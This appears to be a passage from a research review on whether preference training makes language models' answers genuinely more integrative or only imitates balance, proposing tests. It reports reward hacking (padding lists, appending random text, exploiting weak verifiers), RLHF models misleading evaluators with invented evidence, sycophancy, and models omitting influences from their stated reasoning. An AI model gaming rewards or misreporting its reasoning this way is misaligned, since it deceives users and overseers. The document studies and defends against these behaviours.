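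Training can also reduce markdown formatting, such as headings and bullets. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) compared the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B on ten essay topics. The base model produced 28 markdown features in about 8,200 words, while the trained model produced 5 in about 9,200. The paper attributes the drop to RLHF and argues that whether training adds or removes formatting depends on the developer. However, ten topics are very few, and the comparison again includes the effects of training on examples as well as RLHF.

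Raters may also prefer answers that sound confident. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) tested this indirectly by using a model to simulate raters. The model compared correct answers with and without visible backtracking, where the writer abandons one line of reasoning and tries another. On problems from the benchmark LiveBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking chose the answers without backtracking 74 to 78 percent of the time and those with it 19 percent of the time. In a separate test with Gemini 2.0 Pro, the preference persisted when the researchers compared the shortest correct answers of each kind, so brevity does not fully explain it.

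These problems had correct answers, and no people took part, so the figures may not apply to questions like the car ban. If they did, the effect on complexity could be small. A model might write "I would ban all cars. But then people who cannot walk far would lose access, so I would exempt disabled drivers." It could score just as highly by recommending the exemption from the start and explaining the trade-off, so training would hide the change of mind but the answer would still connect the ban to its effect on access.

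The damage would be greater if raters disliked any sign of doubt. They would then prefer "Yes, ban them" to "It depends on the buses", and the model would learn to leave out the condition that connects clean air and access.

Agreement with the user probably affects the two forms of complexity differently. If a user has praised the ban and raters prefer answers that agree with the user, training can push the model to leave out the drivers' case, which lowers dialectical complexity. The model can still give several connected reasons why the user is right, so elaborative complexity might rise. An average score could therefore stay the same while the model became more sycophantic. None of the studies in this section measures how strongly raters reward agreement.

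Kim and colleagues report that evaluators meant to reflect human preferences favoured common arguments over rare ones, and essays by models over essays by people. Training on such judgments would tend to reinforce the convergence that *Argument Collapse* describes. Complexity could rise or fall as a result, because some common arguments, like the one about cleanliness, already present two sides.

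### Training a model to cover more views

Developers can reward a model for presenting many perspectives instead of relying on what raters like. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) did this with small models in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They call the method a form of RLHF, but the reward came from a program that compared each answer with a list of reference perspectives, not from choices between pairs of answers.

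The perspectives came from ValuePrism, a dataset of 218,000 social situations. Fu and colleagues removed near-duplicates and added perspectives until every situation had at least five. They call these perspectives "human", but a language model generated the originals and people then reviewed them, so the models were learning to reproduce another model's version of the range of opinion.

Training had two stages. The models first learned a fixed format from about 16,000 example answers, which another model had written. Each answer had a list of perspectives followed by a summary in ordinary prose. Reinforcement learning on 12,000 situations came next, with the reward

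reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format.

Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that match something in the model's list. A smaller model trained to judge similarity matches them, and each item in the list can match only one reference. Uniqueness is the share of listed perspectives that remain after near-duplicates are merged. The format bonus is worth up to 0.2. The researchers raised the coverage and uniqueness parts in steps, so the formula gives only approximate values.

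The results are good by the method's own standards. The table shows Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, before and after the training, with OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 for comparison. The first measure scores, from 0 to 100, how strongly the answers imply the reference perspectives. The second is an adapted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

| Model | Match with reference perspectives | Adapted OvertonBench |
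|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | .337 |
| Qwen3-8B after training, not asked | 47.2 | .428 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | .441 |

The trained model beat GPT-5.4 on the first test, which used the same kind of situations as its training. On the second test, which better measures how well the habit transfers to new questions, the trained model still improved a lot but scored slightly below GPT-5.4.

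Coverage alone would be a risky training target, as an experiment by Fu and colleagues with a smaller model shows. When they removed the uniqueness reward, answers kept getting longer after about 20 training steps. On questions with five reference perspectives, the match score hardly changed, at 53.9 compared with 54.6, but the uniqueness score fell from 97.7 to 91.4. The model had learned to write more items, which gave it more chances to match a reference. With the uniqueness reward, answer length stabilized without an explicit limit.

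The main evaluations did not measure integration. Fu and colleagues write that the perspectives in an answer should indicate trade-offs, but the reward does not depend on whether they do. The program calculates coverage and uniqueness from the list alone. The summary, where a model would most naturally connect the perspectives, affects only the format bonus, which includes up to 0.05 for repeating the perspectives' names. GPT-5.4 also rated the answers for depth and four other qualities, and the trained models did well, but a deep answer can still treat each perspective separately.

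For the car ban question, this reward could favour a less complex answer that covers more perspectives. Suppose the five reference perspectives are those of residents, shopkeepers, commuters, disabled people and taxpayers. An answer that lists all five without repetition, then names them again in a summary that doesn't connect them, could receive the maximum of 2.0, although it would score 3 for complexity. The earlier answer about delivery vans scores 5 for complexity but considers only residents and shops, so even in the required format it would cover two fifths of the perspectives and receive at most 1.1.

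An answer that covered all five perspectives and explained how they conflict would also earn 2.0, so the reward neither penalises nor encourages integration. A developer who wanted both coverage and integration would need to add a separate reward for connecting perspectives, and make sure that the model could not earn it by ending every answer with "These concerns must be balanced."

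## How to tell a real change from an imitation

Suppose a study finds that a model's complexity scores rose after preference training. A sceptic could accept the scores and still say that the model had only learned to imitate complex thought. The argument goes like this:

1. Raters reward signs of balanced thought, such as "on the other hand" or a closing line about trade-offs.
2. A model can produce these signs more cheaply than it can integrate views.
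3. Training finds the cheapest way to earn a reward.
4. Scores therefore rise without any increase in integration.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the measure gives credit for the signs. AutoIC does, because it counts phrases. Qualified scorers mostly shouldn't, although some might give "The city must strike a balance" a 4 instead of a 3. The argument is therefore a much stronger objection to a study that relies on AutoIC than to one that relies on qualified scorers.

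### How well the premises hold

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) come close to testing the first premise in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on controversial issues and had them rate AI answers about those issues. Some answers followed a fixed format, with a short paragraph for each side and a final sentence acknowledging trade-offs and reasonable disagreement. A model can fill in that format without working out how the two sides' concerns affect each other.

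On a scale from 0 to 1, raters on the more conservative side of each issue gave the two-sided format an average approval of .68, and those on the more liberal side gave it .69. Answers written for one side got about .75 from that side and less than .50 from the other. With equal numbers of raters from both sides, the two-sided format would average about .69 and a one-sided answer .61. The default answers of five leading models would average from about .60 to .67.

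The premise holds fairly well when raters disagree with one another, but a rater whose side is known prefers agreement to balance. The experiment had no condition in which the answer worked through a specific trade-off, so it shows that signs of integration can be enough to win approval, but not whether raters like them as much as integration itself.

Automated raters show similar preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found an 89.5 percent preference for structured answers, and *BiasReducer* (2026) lists hedging among the features that can bias a reward model regardless of an answer's quality. In the forecasting data from *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, the weights that best predicted people's ratings of a rationale correlated at only .06 with those that best predicted accuracy.

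Phrases that signal integration may be easier for a model to learn than integration itself, though no study seems to have measured this. A model can learn "There are trade-offs on both sides" once and use it for almost any contested question, while a sentence about how buses limit the harm of a car ban fits only a few.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for the stock sentence and 0.6 for a sound, specific trade-off. If the model being trained can find such a trade-off for only a quarter of questions, it gains an average of 0.15 points per question, less than the 0.2 from the stock sentence. If it can find one for half, it gains 0.3. The second premise is therefore plausible for weak models but may be false for the strongest current ones, which can probably write a specific trade-off almost as easily as a vague one.

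The third premise depends on the grader. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter assistant using rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a good answer. Another model, the verifier, decided which criteria each answer met. Every 25 training steps, three stronger models checked the criteria that the verifier had newly credited.

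With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the share of new credits that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. The better verifier greatly reduced the credit gained through the shortcut but did not eliminate it.

*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) describes a cruder case. A model rewarded for diversity and for solving maths problems correctly learned to give the correct answer and then add random text. When the researchers reduced the diversity reward for unrelated text, the model added text superficially related to the question instead. This did not happen when a reward model judged the whole response.

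### A study of persuasion, and its critics

The much-cited *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) seemed to show the whole process at work on human evaluators. The researchers trained small models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote a program, and students had ten minutes to check it.

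RLHF made evaluators approve more answers, but the answers were barely more often correct. Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong ones:

| Task | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model made for the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

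On the story questions, the trained models defended wrong answers by selecting or inventing evidence and by making consistent but untrue arguments. The sceptic expects the same to happen with complexity.

Later work weakened the result considerably. In the ICLR blog post *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model did not receive the story. The model could seldom learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not check its answers, so training could only make its arguments sound more convincing.

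The critics reran the version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the model being trained and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during RLHF. When they kept Llama 3.1 but shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story probably explains most of the gain. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. Wen told them that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in earlier research had also lacked it, but the original paper does not mention this choice.

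The critics still consider the general risk plausible, but the experiment now supports a narrower claim, that a model learns to sound right when it can't find the right answer and its grader can't check. That is still a concern for complexity, because a rater who reads an answer about the car ban has no answer key and may not know whether the buses could carry the extra passengers.

### Two replies

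One reply to the imitation argument is that integration in an answer is real however the model came to produce it. As the first section noted, a resident can learn from such an answer either way. This reply is good when a qualified scorer has found the connection in the text, because the sceptic is then wrong to say that the text lacks integration.

An answer can include a trade-off that had no effect on its recommendation. If a model writes "I recommend the ban because the buses are good," a reader will expect it to give different advice to a city with bad buses. If it would recommend the ban there too, the sentence misleads the reader about when the advice applies.

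The other reply is that training may bring out an ability the base model already had. Prompts alone recovered much of Llama 2 Chat's style from its base model, as described in the previous section. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that if a prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, it is reasonable to say the model has it. A higher score could then reflect a real change in how often a model integrates views, even if the base model could already do so.

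This reply doesn't answer the sceptic's main point. A base model has also learned to write empty phrases about balance, and preference training could bring those out just as easily, so only a test can show which of the two it brought out.

### Five meanings of "real"

A change can be real in several senses, and a model could pass the test for one and fail the test for another.

| What "real" means | Result if the change is real | Result if it is an imitation |
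|---|---|---|
| The claims themselves connect the views | The rise in scores survives the removal of connectives and hedges | Most of the rise disappears |
| The answers are more integrated, not just longer | The rise survives at equal length | Most of the rise disappears |
| The considerations affect the verdict | Reversing a consideration that the answer cites changes the verdict more often than before training | It changes the verdict no more often than before |
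| The weighing improves judgment | Forecasts or decisions improve along with the scores | Scores rise but errors do not fall |
| The weighing comes before the verdict | The conflict appears in the model's earlier reasoning, and altering it there alters the answer | It appears only in the answer, or altering it changes nothing |

### Removing markers and matching length

For the first test, an editor removes connectives, hedges and stock phrases from answers written before and after preference training. Qualified scorers then rate the original and edited answers without knowing which version of the model wrote them. Consider these two invented answers:

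> Clean air matters. On the other hand, access matters too. Ultimately, the city must strike a balance.

> A ban would clean the air. However, it would perhaps cut some people off. That said, better buses would bring most of them back, and the cleaner air is worth the loss to the rest.

Editing cuts the first answer to "Clean air matters. Access matters too," and its score might fall from 4 to 3. The second answer loses "However", "perhaps" and "That said" but should keep its score of 5, because it still states the trade-off and what would ease it.

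The editor has to keep words that state a relation, such as "depends on" in "Access depends on the buses", because deleting them destroys the integration. *DynaCF* (2026) uses similar edits to detect when a reward model relies on surface features, and rejects an edit if it shares too few words with the original. That safeguard is not enough here, because an edit that deletes "depends on" still keeps most of the words. A second person should therefore check each edit.

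The simplest way to match length is to ask every version for an answer of 100 to 150 words. Pairing ordinary answers of similar length would be difficult if one version writes much more than another, as Llama 2 Chat did. Setting a length makes the test fairly strict, because even if the rise disappears, the longer answers may have contained integration that the short ones had no room for.

Penalising length during training would be a bad way to match answer lengths. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, applied such a penalty to a small Llama model. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, and neither of these two side effects occurred in a run without the penalty. A researcher who compared complexity after such training could not separate the effect of equal length from that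 of the new overconfidence.

### Reversing a consideration

To test whether the considerations affect the verdict, a researcher can put the relevant facts in the question. In one version, frequent buses serve the city centre until midnight. If the model recommends the ban and cites the buses, the researcher asks again in a new conversation but says that the last bus leaves at six. A control version changes only the colour of the buses.

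The useful figure is how often the verdict changes after the relevant edit minus how often it changes after the irrelevant one. Suppose that before preference training the verdict changes 20 percent of the time after the relevant edit and 5 percent after the irrelevant one. If those rates were 45 and 5 percent after training, that would suggest the model now relies more on the considerations it cites. If they were 21 and 5 percent but complexity scores had risen by a point, the added discussion of buses would seem to have little effect on the verdict.

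A model can weigh a consideration properly and still find that others outweigh it, so an unchanged verdict does not prove that it ignored the buses. Also asking for a rating of the ban from 0 to 100 is better, because the rating can show a smaller shift in the expected direction.

A model can misdescribe the basis for its answer by citing something that made no difference or by leaving out something that did. In a well-known experiment on omissions, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Both models are now old, and omitting a hint is different from pretending to weigh a consideration. Still, the result is a good reason to test a model's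 account of its reasons before accepting it, by changing those reasons and checking whether the answer changes.

### Forecasts and decisions

Each version of the model can also forecast the same few hundred events, all resolved after its training data ended. It should write its rationale before its probability. If preference training made the model better at weighing considerations, its forecasts should have smaller squared errors as well as more complex rationales.

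This test can fail in both directions. Training may improve forecasts for other reasons, such as a better habit of checking how often similar events have happened. Unchanged errors would not prove imitation either, because complexity and accuracy are only weakly related even in people. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* took 30 forecasts on each question and kept only the 10 or 20 with the best-scoring rationales, which did little to improve the combined forecast.

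Decision problems with a known best answer allow more control. A researcher could invent cities where a ban reduces total harm only if the buses can carry enough passengers, then vary the number of seats. A model that weighs access against clean air should recommend the ban only in cities with enough seats. If training has only taught the model to mention both considerations, it will write an equally balanced paragraph about each city, but its recommendations will be no better than before training.

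### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines that reasoning for something close to differentiation and integration. The study used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify reasoning on 8,262 problems for "perspective shifts", where the model explores another viewpoint, and "reconciliation", where it combines conflicting ones. Gemini's classifications agreed substantially with a human rater's (ICC .756).

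DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary assistant, share a base model. After an adjustment for length, R1's reasoning was 21 percentage points more likely than V3's output to contain a perspective shift and 19 points more likely to contain reconciliation. The differences between QwQ-32B and its ordinary counterpart were 38 and 34 points.

Another experiment in the same paper is evidence against the imitation argument. Small models were rewarded only for correct answers and the required format, with no rater to impress, yet their output began to include self-questioning and shifts in perspective. A model's accuracy also improved when the researchers strengthened an internal feature associated with expressing surprise in conversation. Words that look decorative may therefore sometimes help a model reason.

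The experiments mostly used problems that have correct answers, such as maths and science questions, and the training rewarded accurate answers rather than preferred ones. They show that something like integration can be useful to a model, but not that preference training produces it or that a model's reasoning about a car ban determines its verdict.

Editing the reasoning is a more direct test. A researcher can stop the model halfway, change "the buses run until midnight" to "the last bus leaves at six", and let it finish. If the answer never changes, that step probably had little influence. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic made such edits in 2023 and found that models' answers depended heavily on the written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others. A capable model may correct the edited line if it contradicts the question, so the researcher should count corrections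 separately.

### A study on an open model

A single study could combine most of these tests. The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 (2025) would be a good subject because the institute has published the base model and the version produced by each later stage of training (on example answers, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning). Comparing the versions immediately before and after DPO would isolate the effect of preference training, which the Llama 2 study could not do. The institute built the preference pairs largely with other models, so the result might not apply to training on human preferences.

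The researchers would ask both versions the same questions about values, on topics chosen to suit neither political side, and request one answer of 100 to 150 words to each question. They would also collect answers of normal length, since those are what users read. The base model would answer after seeing a few examples, to show how much of the ability it already had. Two qualified people would score the answers from before and after DPO, in both their original and edited forms, and the researchers would run the reversal test on the same questions.

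The published preference data could also be used to test what causes the rise in scores. The researchers could run the DPO stage twice more from the same starting point, with equal numbers of pairs. One run would use randomly selected pairs. The other would use only pairs whose two answers are about the same length and contain about the same number of hedges and connectives. If scores rose in the first run but not in the second, these surface features probably drove the rise. If scores rose equally in both, a sceptic would have to identify some other surface feature that the raters were rewarding.

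The number of answers needed depends on how well the measure agrees with human scores. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference,

answers per group = 15.7 / (r × d)²,

where d is the true difference in standard deviations and r is the measure's correlation with human scores. The constant is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², from the two chosen error rates. A weak measure shrinks the difference that a study can observe from d to r × d, and because the formula squares that product, the cost rises quickly. For a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations:

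| Correlation with human scores | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|
| .46 (AutoIC on single paragraphs) | about 820 |
| .77 (Madl and Cook-Greuter's best result) | about 290 |
| 1.00 (no disagreement) | about 175 |

The middle row treats Madl and Cook-Greuter's intraclass correlation as an ordinary correlation, which is close enough for planning. The formula also assumes independent answers. Five answers to one question provide less information than one answer to each of five questions, so 820 answers to 100 questions would not be enough. Giving both versions the same questions and comparing the scores in pairs would somewhat reduce the sample sizes needed.

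### Why more answers may not help

The calculation assumes that the measure makes the same kinds of error before and after training. If the errors change, collecting more answers doesn't correct the problem and can make a false conclusion more likely. Suppose preference training has no effect on complexity but makes a model use "on the other hand" more often, and AutoIC's scores rise by 0.2 standard deviations as a result. A study with 100 answers per group would have a 29 percent chance of reporting a significant rise, and a study with 820 per group would have a 98 percent chance.

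Reward models have the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical review with the same main title as the textbook cited earlier, explains that a reward model can predict preferences well on the answers it learned from and still fail once training has changed the answers. Likewise, a correlation of .77 on UBC's training passages guarantees little about the tool's accuracy on the output of a model trained with DPO. To correct for this, researchers can have people score a sample of answers from the model before and after DPO, then subtract the change in the tool's error from the measured change, as in the validation procedure described earlier.

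### If the score became the training target

A developer who valued integrative complexity might be tempted to reward it directly. AutoIC would be a terrible reward. By its published rules, the following answer should score above 3, because it contains a differentiation phrase worth 2 points and an integration phrase:

> Ban cars. On the other hand, ban cars. This is integrated with banning cars.

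A penalty during training usually keeps the model's output close to ordinary writing, so training could put the same phrases into fluent paragraphs, where readers would be less likely to notice them.

A model rater would be harder to fool, but the errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found are the ones that matter most here. They classified 53,447 cases in which the verifier gave credit and the three stronger models did not. In 33 percent, the criterion required two things and the answer contained only one. In another 17 percent, the main claim was present but the required reason, contrast or qualification was missing. A rater that made these mistakes could give a 5 to an answer that mentions clean air and access but not how they conflict. The strong verifier made far fewer errors, but of the same kinds and in almost the same proportions.

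Even accurate grading misses qualities that the rubric doesn't score. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that after training with a strong verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the model from before this training on 78.4 percent. About 90 percent of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and its answers became less factually correct, relevant and concise.

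A complexity score also rises when an answer presents a second view as legitimate and connects the two views, with no penalty for false claims. Training on the score would therefore encourage false balance on settled questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism, even if the scorer were perfectly accurate.

Developers could penalize the tricks they notice. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains models to describe images, allows one to three hedges in a typical caption and reduces the reward for each one beyond that. A similar rule might stop a model from getting a score of 2 just by hedging. But Lamparth and colleagues found that removing one shortcut can push training towards another, and none of the 30 published fixes they reviewed came with enough evidence to rule this out. They recommend measuring several features at once in the newly trained model's answers, since a test on old answers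 cannot show whether a new shortcut has replaced the old one.

Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers as the training judge, on questions unlike those used in training. A growing gap between the two grades suggests that the model is learning to score well with the training judge without giving better answers. When the judges grade complexity, qualified people should occasionally replace the stronger judge, because two models can both overrate the same phrases.

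The safer course is to reward accuracy and usefulness in training and use the complexity score only for evaluation. Even then, a developer who trains twenty versions and releases the one with the highest score is still optimizing for the score, though much more weakly than by training on it. The released version should therefore be tested on new questions, by scorers who had no part in choosing it.
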